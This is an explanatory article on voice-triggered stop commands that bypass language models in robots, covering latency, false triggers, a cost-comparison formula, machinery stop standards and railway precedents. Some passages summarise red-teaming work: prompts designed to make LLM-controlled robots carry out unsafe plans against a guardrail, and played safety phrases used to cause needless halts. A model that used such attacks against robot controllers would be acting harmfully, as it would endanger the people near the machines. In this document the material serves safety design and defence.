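# Stop commands that bypass the model: direct execution of safety keywords in machines under human supervision

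## How a spoken stop reaches the motors

Robot arms, home robots and cars all offer some form of voice control. In many recent research systems, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) interprets the spoken command before the machine moves. This lets users phrase a request however they like, but the model takes time and sometimes makes mistakes. Delays and mistakes matter far more for "stop" than for "pick up the red cube".

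Some designers therefore send a few words by a shorter route. A *safety keyword* is a word or short phrase, usually "stop", that triggers a fixed safety action. A *keyword detector* checks whether somebody said or typed it, and a *controller* turns accepted commands into motor signals. The *direct path* runs from the detector to the controller without passing through an interpreting model that could delay or block the command. All other commands take the *model path*, where a language model, or a simpler intent classifier that sorts sentences into a fixed set of requests, interprets the command before anything moves. The direct path saves time and removes a point of failure, but the machine acts on a sound without any check on who made it or why.

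*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok that takes spoken instructions in ordinary English and sends them through a planner, but lets safety keywords bypass it. The arm is a UR3e, a small model from the Danish maker Universal Robots. Its speech module repeatedly records from the microphone, submits the audio to the commercial transcription service AssemblyAI, polls for the result and publishes the recognised text to the rest of the robot. Post-processing adds punctuation and capitals and removes hesitations. An instruction goes to the planner only if it ends with the word "execute" (an earlier version waited for three seconds of silence instead). Safety keywords travel on a separate high-priority channel. When the module picks up "STOP", the arm halts until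 somebody says "OKAY".

Sangchai and colleagues describe no separate detector for "STOP", so the word appears to depend on the same microphone and transcription service as every other command. The direct path in this arm therefore seems to begin only after the service has transcribed the word.

### The model path, step by step

Suppose somebody beside the moving arm shouts "stop", and suppose the high-priority channel did not exist.

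The sound first has to reach the microphone in usable form. Robots are noisy, and the small humanoid NAO has its microphones near its cooling fans, according to *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots. People also talk differently in noisy places. *Deep Speech* (2014) describes the Lombard effect, the involuntary shift in pitch and inflection when speakers try to overcome noise, and points out that recordings collected in quiet rooms lack it. To capture the effect, the developers played loud noise to their speakers through headphones. Shouting changes the voice further, altering many of its acoustic properties, according to research reviewed in *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020). Recognisers have improved a good deal since the 2014 and 2020 papers, but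 a frightened person's "stop" may well be the version of the word that appeared least often in a recogniser's training data.

Sometimes a spoken stop fails because the microphone is off. The humanoid robot Pepper has no echo cancellation, so *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) mutes its microphone whenever it talks. The user can tap the screen to interrupt its speech, but the robot cannot hear a "stop" shouted while it is talking. This is a *missed stop*, in which a person asks for the safety action and it does not run.

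Speech recognition comes next, and it can delay the word, drop it or mistake it for another. Many systems filter the audio first. The arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) applies a loudness threshold of −40 dB, so it could miss a faint call from across the room. The same system sends audio to a recognition service in one-second chunks. A stop word at the start of a chunk waits most of a second before the system sends it, and a word that straddles two chunks may arrive as two halves that the service can't recognize. Recognition over the network adds a further delay, which Li and colleagues describe as variable. They describe the delay for recognition on board the robot as low and predictable.

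A robot that waits for the final transcript can't act on "stop" until the speech service decides that the speaker has finished. AssemblyAI's *Turn detection*, a documentation page that may cover newer models than the one in the Bangkok arm, says the service estimates this from both the silence and the words so far. If the words look incomplete, it can hold the turn open until the silence reaches 640, 1,280 or 2,560 milliseconds, depending on the preset. A lone "stop" reads as complete, so the turn should end quickly. But people in trouble rarely say just one word, and the final transcript of "Stop, stop, no, not that one, stop" arrives only after the shouting ends. Partial transcripts come sooner, shortly after speech begins and then roughly every second, but the service may revise them, so a robot that acts on partial text can halt on a "stop" that the final text no longer contains.

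The recognised text now goes to the language model. In the Bangkok arm, a bare "stop" would not reach the model because it does not end with "execute". Even if it did, the model would still have to produce an output that other software can turn into a halt, and this can go wrong in several ways.

A spoken stop may reach the motors too late if it has to pass through a language model. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech interface for a feeding robot in which the language model has to call a function to stop the robot. When an earlier version was demonstrated to members of the public, network traffic and model processing delayed the robot's response to a command by a few seconds, which is a long time if a spoon is moving toward someone's mouth. Some users repeated themselves because they could not tell whether the robot had registered the command.

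The model may also reply in words when it should act. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on a humanoid robot to begin its output with a special marker whenever the robot should halt. Before this training, the model never responded correctly to a stop request. Its common failures across all kinds of instruction included saying that it could not interact with the physical world and describing a plan instead of issuing a command. After training, the robot stopped in all thirty trials, so a stop command can work through the model if the model has been trained for it. However, thirty trials on one robot are too few to establish much about rare failures, and even rare failures matter for a stop command.

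The reply may also come in the wrong form. In the mobile robot of *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), a script converts ChatGPT's reply into a movement command and publishes nothing if the reply is in a form it doesn't allow for. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. The researchers gave a small language model 132 hazardous commands for an industrial controller. Without a safety instruction in the prompt, the model proposed an action for 123 of them and explicitly refused one. Three replies named no action, and five could not be parsed. An unreadable reply keeps a hazardous command from running, but it also keeps a stop command from running, which leaves the machine moving.

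The command next reaches the planner, which has three layers in the Bangkok arm. In the top layer, a language model either lists subtasks directly or writes the request as a formal planning problem for a conventional solver to solve. A second language-model agent then converts the subtasks into calls to the robot's functions, and a motion planner computes the trajectories. This design is poorly suited to "stop" because a planning problem needs a goal, and "stop" doesn't have one. The user also reviews each plan before it runs, so a stop command handled as a plan wouldn't take effect until the user approved it.

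A stop can also be delayed by other commands. The system in *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters, 2023) places recognised commands in a queue. If a stop were queued like any other command, it would take effect only after the arm had finished the motion the person wanted to interrupt. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in other interactive robots, many of which have to complete the current action or cycle of model computation before they can process a new instruction.

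The stop command reaches the controller and the motors last. The controller must discard any remaining part of a trajectory it accepted earlier. The motors then need time and distance to bring a moving mass to rest, and Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists configurable limits on both. The goal is a *safe state*, a condition in which the machine, left alone, harms nobody. A stationary arm with an empty gripper and no one against it is in a safe state. Stopping does not guarantee this, because an arm can obey the command and halt while pressing somebody's hand to the table.

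### The direct path

On the direct path, the same shout passes through the microphone and a detector, and then a message goes to the controller. This path skips the language model, the planner, the approval screen and the queue, and so avoids their delays and failures. The idea predates the current language-model robots. Telkes and colleagues gave their stop command a high-priority channel around the queue in 2023, when their system only matched recognised words to actions. The path starts at different points in different systems. In the Bangkok arm it seems to start at the transcription service's output, whereas Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, run a stop detector on the device itself, so the command doesn't have to cross the network either.

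A spoken "stop" always has to be classified before it can be executed, so the phrase "without classification" can be literally true only of typed input. A program can compare the typed characters s-t-o-p with a stored string, but the microphones these systems use deliver 16,000 numbers a second, and no two utterances of "stop" produce the same numbers. A typical keyword detector scores how closely the latest stretch of sound resembles the word and compares this score with a threshold, which makes it a small classifier with two classes. A design that searches a transcript, as the Bangkok arm appears to, relies on a much bigger classifier. Sangchai and colleagues list its stages as feature extraction, acoustic modelling, language modelling and decoding, so an estimate of which words are likely to occur together affects whether "stop" appears in the transcript.

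The direct path recognises the sound of a word but does not interpret its meaning. For example, a technician next to the arm might say into her phone, "I'll stop by at four," and the arm would freeze in the middle of a lift. This is a *false trigger*, a safety action that runs though nobody asked for it. The recogniser correctly detected "stop", so better recognition would not prevent this kind of false trigger, though it would reduce others. A language model might have caught the error from the rest of the sentence, but the direct path bypasses it.

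Everything that arrives this way is *unverified input*, a signal that nobody has checked for sender, intent or truth. If a character in a radio drama playing in the workshop says "stop", the controller receives the same message as it would from a person with a trapped finger, even though nobody in the room said it and it wasn't about the arm.

### A button needs neither

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake. A spoken stop on the direct path only partly meets this standard, because it bypasses the language model but still depends on a recogniser, which is usually a trained model too.

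The *emergency stop*, the stop function that machinery standards require, is normally a hard-wired button, such as the red pushbutton of a Universal Robots arm. Pressing it brings the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power to the drives. According to Universal Robots, two independent hardware channels monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable the function. Room noise does not affect the button, which works without scoring a sound or detecting when a speaker has finished. Sangchai and colleagues also call their spoken "STOP" an emergency stop, but it is not one in the machinery sense because it travels as a software message.

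The stop button also delivers unverified input, since it does not check who pressed it or why. But the radio cannot trigger it, because someone has to be within reach to press it. This requirement is also the button's main weakness. The robot in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) has a stop button on its head for a researcher or caregiver to press, and a user with quadriplegia cannot be expected to reach it. The best reason to have a spoken stop as well as the button is to help such users and people whose hands are full or trapped.

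### Triggering, approving, supervising

Descriptions of robots like the Bangkok arm often say there is a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers three different jobs. One is to *trigger* an action, by saying "pick up the red cube and place it on the table, execute". Another is to *approve* the action beforehand, by reading the resulting plan and accepting it or correcting it with "swap the action order". The third is to *supervise* the arm as it moves, ready to interrupt it by saying "STOP". One operator can do all three jobs at the Bangkok arm, but in the quadriplegia study the user commands the robot and a caregiver or researcher stands by the button.

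When a supervisor shouts "STOP", the direct path triggers a new action, the halt, which nobody reviews before it runs. Any approval came earlier, when the designer chose the word and fixed its effect. Padmanabha and colleagues considered it impractical for a person to inspect the language model's code before each action of an assistive robot, because the interface should respond immediately. Reviewing a stop seems even less practical, since it leaves less time than feeding someone a spoonful of yogurt.

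Supervision has a weakness when the operator can interrupt only by voice, because the machine keeps going if the operator is silent, even if the operator has fainted. The three-position enabling switch, which the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1 makes mandatory, avoids this problem. In manual mode, the arm moves only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if the operator lets go, as someone who faints would, or clenches the hand in panic.

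## Deciding which commands may skip the model

The designer of a direct path must decide in advance which words may use it. Xiao and Cossovich allow two, "stop" and "pause". Their wheelchair-mounted arm can also move, grasp, release and return home, but these requests go first to a language model and then to a conventional program that applies five checks. The program rejects a request if, for example, the arm has no trained routine for it, the target is out of view or an interruption is still active. Xiao and Cossovich want stopping to work even when the network or the model fails, which explains why they included "stop" but not why they left out "release". Comparing the possible harms can explain both choices.

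### The expected cost of each route

Suppose the keyword detector has just matched a phrase. The machine can act on it directly or pass it to the model, and the better choice depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the matched phrase is a real request.
- F is the cost of acting when nobody asked.
- M is the cost of missing a real request.
- D is the cost of the extra delay on the model path.
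- m is the chance that the model misses a real request.
- a is the chance that the model passes a false one, so that the machine acts on it anyway.

If the machine acts directly, the only losses come from false matches, and the expected cost is (1 − p)F.

On the model path, a real request has an expected loss of mM + D, because the model misses some requests and delays the rest. (This counts a delay even for missed requests, but the difference is negligible if m is small.) A false match has an expected loss of aF. The overall expected loss is therefore p(mM + D) + (1 − p)aF.

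Acting directly is better when

p(mM + D) > (1 − p)(1 − a)F.

The left side is the harm that the model's misses and delays would do to people who meant what they said. The right side is the cost of the false matches that the model would have caught. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (1 − a)F / ((1 − a)F + mM + D).

### "Stop" and "resume" in numbers

Take "stop" on an arm that works next to a person. The following figures are illustrative, and the costs are in arbitrary units. A needless halt costs 5, a missed stop 10,000 and a late stop 100. The model misses 5% of real requests (m = 0.05) and passes 10% of false ones (a = 0.1). The threshold is

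(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 10,000 + 100) = 4.5 / 604.5, or about 0.7%.

So the arm should halt at once even if 133 of every 134 matches are false.

For "resume", with the same model, F is 10,000 because a needless restart can drive the arm into somebody who is still reaching under it. The loss is 5 for a missed "resume", because the user has to repeat it, and 1 for a late one. The threshold is 9,000 / 9,001.25, or about 99.99%. Acting directly would reduce the expected loss only if fewer than one match in about 7,200 were false.

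Some inputs can overturn the verdict on "stop" and others hardly matter:

| Change to the "stop" example | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| The model catches every false match (a = 0) | 0.8% |
| The model never misses a real stop (m = 0) | 4.3% |
| The model never misses and is almost instant (m = 0, D = 1) | 82% |
| Only one real stop in a hundred is an emergency | 42% |
| A needless halt costs 5,000 | 88% |

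A more accurate model barely weakens the case for the direct path if the model is still slow, but one that was both accurate and fast would remove most of that case. In the emergency row, the other ninety-nine stops are assumed to cause a harm of 5 if missed and none if late, as when someone being fed has had enough yogurt. The average M then falls to about 105 and the average D to 1. A designer who assumes that every "stop" signals an emergency will therefore set the threshold much too low for some machines. The last row applies to machines that are dangerous to stop.

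### The inputs that are hard to estimate

The least certain input is usually p, because it depends on the room as much as on the detector. Xiao and Cossovich point out that caregivers' speech reaches the microphone as easily as the user's. Their arm halted on all 20 stop commands in a test, but they don't report how often it halted without a command, so p remains unknown. Suppose a household produces one real stop a week and nineteen false matches a day. Then p is 1 in 134, right at the threshold in the first example. Few people would put up with such a machine for long. The formula's weakness is that it treats F as constant, when the nineteenth needless halt of the day does more harm than the first if it persuades somebody to switch the feature off. Somebody who deliberately triggers needless halts can lower p further.

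The harm from delay, D, depends on what the machine is doing. In the test by Xiao and Cossovich, the median time from the end of the word to the last joint motion was 210 milliseconds. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second covers at most about 5 centimetres in that time. It covers half a metre in two seconds, a plausible delay for a language model reached over a network. If the arm is already stationary, or nobody is near it, D is close to zero.

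Estimating m takes many trials because the misses that matter are rare. If a model stops correctly in all of n trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The thirty successful stops that Liu and colleagues recorded are therefore compatible with an m of almost 10%. Xiao and Cossovich's language model handled 55 of 60 spoken test commands correctly, including ambiguous remarks and remarks not meant for the arm. They do not say how many of the five errors were missed requests and how many were false requests that got through, so the result gives neither m nor a. One person, the first author, spoke all the commands.

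M is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that the designer must assign a number to an injury such as a crushed finger. But the number seldom needs to be precise. If M in the first example were 2,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would be about 2%, and "stop" would still qualify in most rooms. The estimates matter most for commands whose thresholds fall in the middle of the range.

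### Four tests for a command

Designers who cannot fill in the formula can put four questions to each command.

The first criterion is whether the action leads to a safe state from every operating state of the machine. If it does, F is small. The second is whether somebody can undo the action, because a mistaken action does little harm if it is easy to reverse. The third is whether the command works without parameters such as a distance or a direction. A keyword detector registers only that somebody said the words, so the machine would have to guess any parameters and could take the wrong action even when the request was real. The last is whether a delay would do harm. If it would not, there is time to run the model, and the direct path gains little.

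| Command | Safe state from every operating state? | Can somebody undo it? | Free of parameters? | Is delay costly? | Direct path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | On most machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause | On most machines | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, if the pause holds until a person ends it |
| Slow down | No | Yes | Only with a preset speed | Sometimes | Only with a preset speed |
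| Release | No | Not if the load falls | Yes | Yes, if a hand is trapped | Only under a fixed condition |
| Lower | No | Not if somebody is underneath | No | Sometimes | No |
| Back away | No | Partly | No | Sometimes | No |
| Resume | No | Not if it injures somebody | Yes | No | No |

"Pause" may skip the model because it halts the machine in the same way as "stop" and differs only in what happens later. A frightened person might also use either word. A pause that ended by itself after ten seconds would not qualify, because the machine would resume without being told to.

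"Slow down" fails the first test, because a slow arm can still press somebody against a table. But dropping to a low preset speed rarely makes matters worse, so F is small and, by the formula, acting at once is often better. Somebody who needs the machine to halt may say "slow down" and still be hit at the lower speed, so a designer might prefer to treat the phrase as another word for "stop".

"Release" is the difficult case. If a person's fingers are caught in the gripper, it should open immediately, but if it is holding a heavy casting above somebody's foot, opening it could cause a serious injury. With F at 2,000 and the other figures from the "stop" example, the threshold is 75%, so whether "release" should skip the model depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. It could help to let the command open the gripper directly only when a force sensor at the wrist registers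 no hanging load, which a few lines of ordinary code can check without a language model.

"Lower" and "back away" are troublesome because both start a new movement into a space nobody has checked. Neither command specifies how far the machine should go, and "back away" doesn't specify a direction. An arm that is pressing on a hand might free the hand by retreating, or might drag it along. Xiao and Cossovich's choice is consistent with these tests, since "release" and "home" go through their checks and only the two halting words skip them.

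### The spoken "OKAY"

The "OKAY" that restarts the Bangkok arm works as a "resume" command, so with the figures above it would need a p of about 99.99%. Few words are less likely to reach that, because people say "okay" constantly. They have special reason to say it just after an emergency halt, as in "Are you okay?" or "Okay, hold still, I'll get the key." A needless restart is also most harmful then, because somebody may still have a hand under the gripper.

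The arm is stricter about ordinary requests, because the user reviews each plan before the arm carries it out. Sangchai and colleagues describe no such review between "OKAY" and the restart.

Sending "OKAY" through the model would help, but not enough, because a model with a = 0.1 would still restart the arm on one stray "okay" in ten. The formula only compares direct execution with going through the model, so it can't show whether a command is too dangerous for both.

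American crane rules treat restarting as a separate decision. Under a rule reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a crane operator who becomes aware of a safety problem and needs to talk to the signal person, the worker who guides the crane with agreed signals, must stop. Work must not resume until both agree that the problem has been resolved. By this standard, "OKAY" could signal a wish to continue, but restarting the arm should require a deliberate act that nobody performs in casual conversation.

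### Always obey a stop

Designers disagree about whether anything should be able to overrule "stop", even once it qualifies for the direct path. Some would always obey it, others would have a model assess the context first, and others would halt at once and interpret the word afterwards.

Crane work has the clearest precedent for obeying a stop command unconditionally. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices*, a crane operator responds to signals only from the appointed signal person but obeys a stop signal from anyone. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) likewise requires the operator to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". A companion rule requires anyone who notices a safety problem to alert the operator or the signal person by giving the stop signal.

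These rules fit the formula. The person who sees a load swinging toward a worker may be a stranger to the operator, and the worker could be hurt while the operator asked for credentials. A needless stop wastes a few minutes. People can also rely on unconditional obedience, an advantage the formula leaves out. Somebody who knows that "stop" always works does not spend time wondering whether the machine will accept the request.

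But the crane rules remove only the check on who gave the signal. The human operator still judges whether a shout is a stop signal and would not halt a lift because a passer-by said "I'll stop by at four", whereas a keyword detector would. The precedent therefore supports ignoring the speaker's identity but gives much less support for ignoring the rest of the sentence.

### Let a model weigh the context

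Advocates of context-aware safety observe that the same movement can be harmless or harmful depending on what is around it. Barez's example is a kettle that pours boiling water with the same tilt and flow into a mug or onto a child's hand. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe hazards that geometry alone does not reveal, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They consider it infeasible to list all such hazards in advance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) tests a robot in scenes where avoiding obstacles is not enough, because some objects make the space around them dangerous and some arrangements mark an area as off limits.

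The same argument applies to rules that halt a machine. Alexander Robey says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough for robots in the past because designers could anticipate most of the risks. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which shutting down is the wrong response. A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule about hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its gripper. They would prefer the robot to increase its clearance from the child to 1 metre, instead of the 0.3 metres it would keep just to avoid a collision, then slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away.

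The example is a thought experiment, and the robot's own monitoring triggers the halt. A parent who sees the child and shouts "stop" may know something the robot doesn't, for instance that the child has a hand on the counter behind the pan.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail in which a language model reads general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a map of the robot's surroundings. The model turns these into specific constraints in a formal logic, for example that the robot must never drive to the spot where a person is standing. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and substitutes a safe plan if the check fails. In tests with prompts designed to make the robot misbehave, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, and the robot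 still completed all the safe tasks. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attackers could see the guardrail's internal state and the map.

These are good results for deciding whether a robot should start something, but they do not show that a model should decide whether it stops. RoboGuard depends on an accurate, current map. In one trial the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them, and RoboGuard produced no relevant constraint until a person appeared on the map. A guardrail with the same limitation could classify a shouted "stop" as unfounded because a trapped hand was missing from its map.

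Steinberg and Gal (2026) study a case closer to a spoken "stop" in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. They simulated a home robot in which a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, received a camera picture and a transcript of nearby speech. They played it short safety phrases when there was no emergency and tried to reduce needless halts by changing the prompt. When the prompt treated audio as trustworthy, four models halted an average of 68% of the time in response to the phrases that caused the most halts. A prompt that told the models to regard all audio as unreliable cut this to 12%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model answered 88% of the phrases by acknowledging them and waiting rather than halting.

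This result is damaging because a model that passes real and false warnings at the same rate adds delay and missed warnings without separating the two. In the formula, equal rates mean a = 1 − m. The threshold for "stop" then cannot exceed F / (F + M), which is 0.05% with the figures above, whatever the designer writes in the prompt.

Steinberg and Gal tested prompts in simulation, on fairly small models without access to data such as motor temperature, so more capable models with more sensors may do better. They recommend putting the safeguards outside the language model, for example by checking the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model or by using a separate classifier for safety words.

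### How advocates of independent layers answer

Advocates of independent safety layers mostly accept that fixed limits cannot account for context, but they object to letting a model make the final decision. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues from experience in robotics that stronger guarantees often require separating safety from capability. Despite the hot pan example, Kim and colleagues insist on a last check on motor commands that no plan can bypass, because even a well-trained model will sometimes meet a situation that its training did not cover. They divide the work between a motion filter and a model because the filter cannot infer when handing over a knife is dangerous, while a model that can is too slow to prevent a collision.

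They also doubt that a second model would catch many of the first one's mistakes. Models from different companies may share training data and design choices, so both may make the same mistake at the same time. A guardrail built on a large model also takes time to run. Sinha and colleagues point out that asking a human whenever the robot is unsure also adds delay and can overwhelm the operators.

Some people belong to both camps. Barez, who argues for the physical emergency brake, also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which calls for layered, context-aware guardrails. The positions are compatible if the context-aware layer controls what the machine may start and the fixed layer can always stop it. They still conflict in cases like the hot pan, where stopping itself creates the danger.

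### Halt first, interpret afterwards

The third position avoids much of this conflict. The machine halts as soon as the detector matches "stop", and a model then works out what the person meant. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for their system, in which the fast check on motor commands makes conservative adjustments while the slower model is still reasoning. Halting first removes the harm caused by waiting for the model, and the later interpretation can reduce F because a technician who was only talking on the phone can use the arm again sooner. The later interpretation does not help if the halt does its damage immediately.

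The benefit of bypassing the model depends on whether the model may then restart the machine by itself. Suppose one match in ten is real (p = 0.1) and the other figures are those of the "stop" example. If the arm waits for a person after every halt, false matches cause an average loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the model can restart the arm, it will wrongly dismiss 5% of the real stops, for an average loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 50, even if false halts then cause no loss. The person may have moved clear during the halt, which would lower M (10,000 here), but M would have to fall below 900 before automatic restart gave the smaller loss.

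The model can provide most of its benefit without that power. It can display the transcribed sentence, label it as probably not a command, and offer an option to continue. The technician then reads "I'll stop by at four", looks at the arm and decides whether to restart it.

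## Choosing what the stop does and how the machine restarts

A machine can stop abruptly or gently, and its motors can keep or lose power afterwards. Makers of robots and drives describe these options with the three stop categories of IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment.

### Three ways to stop

In a category 0 stop, the machine removes power from its motors at once. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and then lose power. A category 2 stop is also a controlled halt, but the power stays on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies these definitions to robot arms. According to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories.

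A category 0 stop cuts the power, so nothing can drive the machine or steer it as it slows. Each joint of an arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it continues along the path until it stands still, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains. A motor without a brake coasts after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users of the company's drives to stay out of the machine's working area until the coasting ends.

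A category 1 stop takes a little longer. ABB's IRC5 robot controller uses it by default, braking with the motors and removing power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. An arm that slowed evenly from 250 millimetres per second to a stop over that second would travel another 12.5 centimetres.

Category 2 lets the machine resume quickly and hold a position that it could not hold without power, but a fault in the control system can still move it. An emergency stop must therefore be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to an extract from IEC 60204-1 in a manual by the motor maker JVL. The manual may quote an older edition of the standard, so a designer should check the wording against the current text.

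### Whether a spoken word can be an emergency stop

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850:2015) sets out what an emergency stop has to do. This edition is still in force, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

A single human action must be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must hold until somebody resets it by hand, and no start command may affect the stopped operations before then. It must stop dangerous movements without creating new hazards, and it must not interfere with other protections, such as those for freeing trapped people or putting out a fire. The design must also let people press the button without first having to consider the effects, such as what else will lose power.

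A spoken "stop" is not an emergency stop device under ISO 13850, even though saying it is arguably a single human action. ISO defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", and a microphone is not actuated by hand. Standards for particular types of machine take precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ, so one of them could in principle allow voice. It would still have to address the requirement that the function work at all times, which Pepper, for example, could not meet while its microphone was muted.

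A machine with a spoken stop therefore still needs its emergency stop button. Under ISO 13850, even the button only complements guards and other safeguards and may not replace them. But a spoken stop can follow most of the same rules as the button, including priority over other functions and a manual reset.

Under ISO 13850, each emergency stop device has a *span of control*, the part of the machinery that it stops. This is normally the whole machine, and people must be able to tell what a given button covers. The rule needs some adaptation for voice commands, because a shouted "stop" doesn't show which machine it covers. If three arms share a workshop and all detect the word, working out which arm the speaker meant requires interpreting the sentence. It is simpler for every arm that detects the word to stop, unless stopping them together creates a hazard, as it might if two arms are carrying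 one sheet of glass.

### Machines that fall when they lose power

A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls when its motors lose power. Some models weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). If one loses power, it "can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva said in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

A Category 0 stop drops the robot immediately, and a Category 1 stop drops it once it has halted, unless the controlled part of the stop also lowers it to the floor. ISO 13850 allows for this, because it mentions a predetermined shutdown sequence as one way to stop a machine appropriately. A humanoid could stop walking, kneel or sit, and only then lose power, but this takes time, floor space and working joints. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, its 80-kilogram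 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low.

Designers of balancing robots don't yet have a finished safety standard to follow when choosing what the stop does. Most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable at rest, according to a report on humanoids from the engineering association IEEE (2025). In a proposal for a new standard, the British standards body BSI notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

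The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. An ISO committee was reviewing it in June 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Robotics*. The draft covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes household robots and anything that flies. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. An international standard for walking robots was published in 2026, but *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes it as a set of performance tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles, which would not specify how such a robot should stop.

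A drone in flight has the same problem, but can fall further. If its motors stop at 50 metres, it can hit the ground at about 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, compared with about 3 from half a metre. It should therefore respond to "stop" by hovering, then land if the ground below is clear, because its battery limits how long it can hover. Cutting the motors makes sense once the drone has landed, or if it is so low that its rotors are a greater danger to somebody than its fall. ISO 13850 exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a drone at 50 metres could well be one of them.

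Grippers differ in what they do without power. An electromagnet drops a steel plate, and a vacuum cup drops a box once its vacuum is lost. A gripper held closed by springs keeps its grip, which stops a casting from falling but can also keep a person's hand trapped. ISO 13850 notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. An arm can therefore need two power supplies, one that the stop cuts and one that stays on.

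### The train in the tunnel

Railways have long experience with a stop command that anybody can give. On 16 April 1991, an arsonist set fire to the rear car of a commuter train in Zürich. The train was already in the Hirschengraben Tunnel when a passenger noticed the fire and pulled the emergency brake. The driver could not reach the controllers by radio and had to leave the train to telephone them. A second train, coming from the other end, stopped to pick up passengers but then lost power, so everybody had to walk out to Stadelhofen station. Nobody was hurt. *Fire in a Commuter Train* (Fermaud, Jenne and Muller, 1995) reconstructs the first fifteen minutes and describes the rescue as the passengers experienced it.

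The passenger did what anyone would expect, but the train stopped before it reached Stadelhofen, leaving its passengers in a dark tunnel that was filling with smoke. A stop in a tunnel can have far worse results. In November 2000, a burning funicular stopped in a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria, and 155 people died.

*Sicherheit in bestehenden Tunnels* (Bundesamt für Verkehr, 2005) sets out the Swiss Federal Office of Transport's requirements for existing railway tunnels, based on the principle that a burning train should leave the tunnel. In the longer or busier tunnels, if somebody pulls the emergency brake on a new passenger train, the driver must be able to choose where the train stops or set off again immediately. These trains must also be able to keep running for 15 minutes while on fire, which is enough to travel 20 kilometres at 80 kilometres per hour. Trains that don't give the driver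 this control over the brake must carry a sign telling passengers not to pull it in tunnels.

The sign is the weaker solution because a frightened passenger has to remember where the train is before acting, and ISO 13850 is meant to spare people that kind of deliberation. With the override, the passenger does the same thing everywhere, and only the train's response changes.

SIST's *Railway applications* (2022), the European standard for passenger alarms, lets the driver keep the train moving after an alarm or stop it at a safe location. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform, where passengers can get out, or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm, so only a driver who is awake and responding can postpone the stop.

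Newer tunnels also have places designed for stopping. In the Brenner Base Tunnel, a burning train continues to the next emergency station, where passengers can escape into a central tunnel, according to BBT SE's *The Brenner Base Tunnel*. After a fire in 2008, the Channel Tunnel's operators decided to equip each bore with two "safe stations". A burning lorry shuttle is to continue to one of them and stop at an exact point beside an exit to the other bore, the trade journal *Tunnel* reports.

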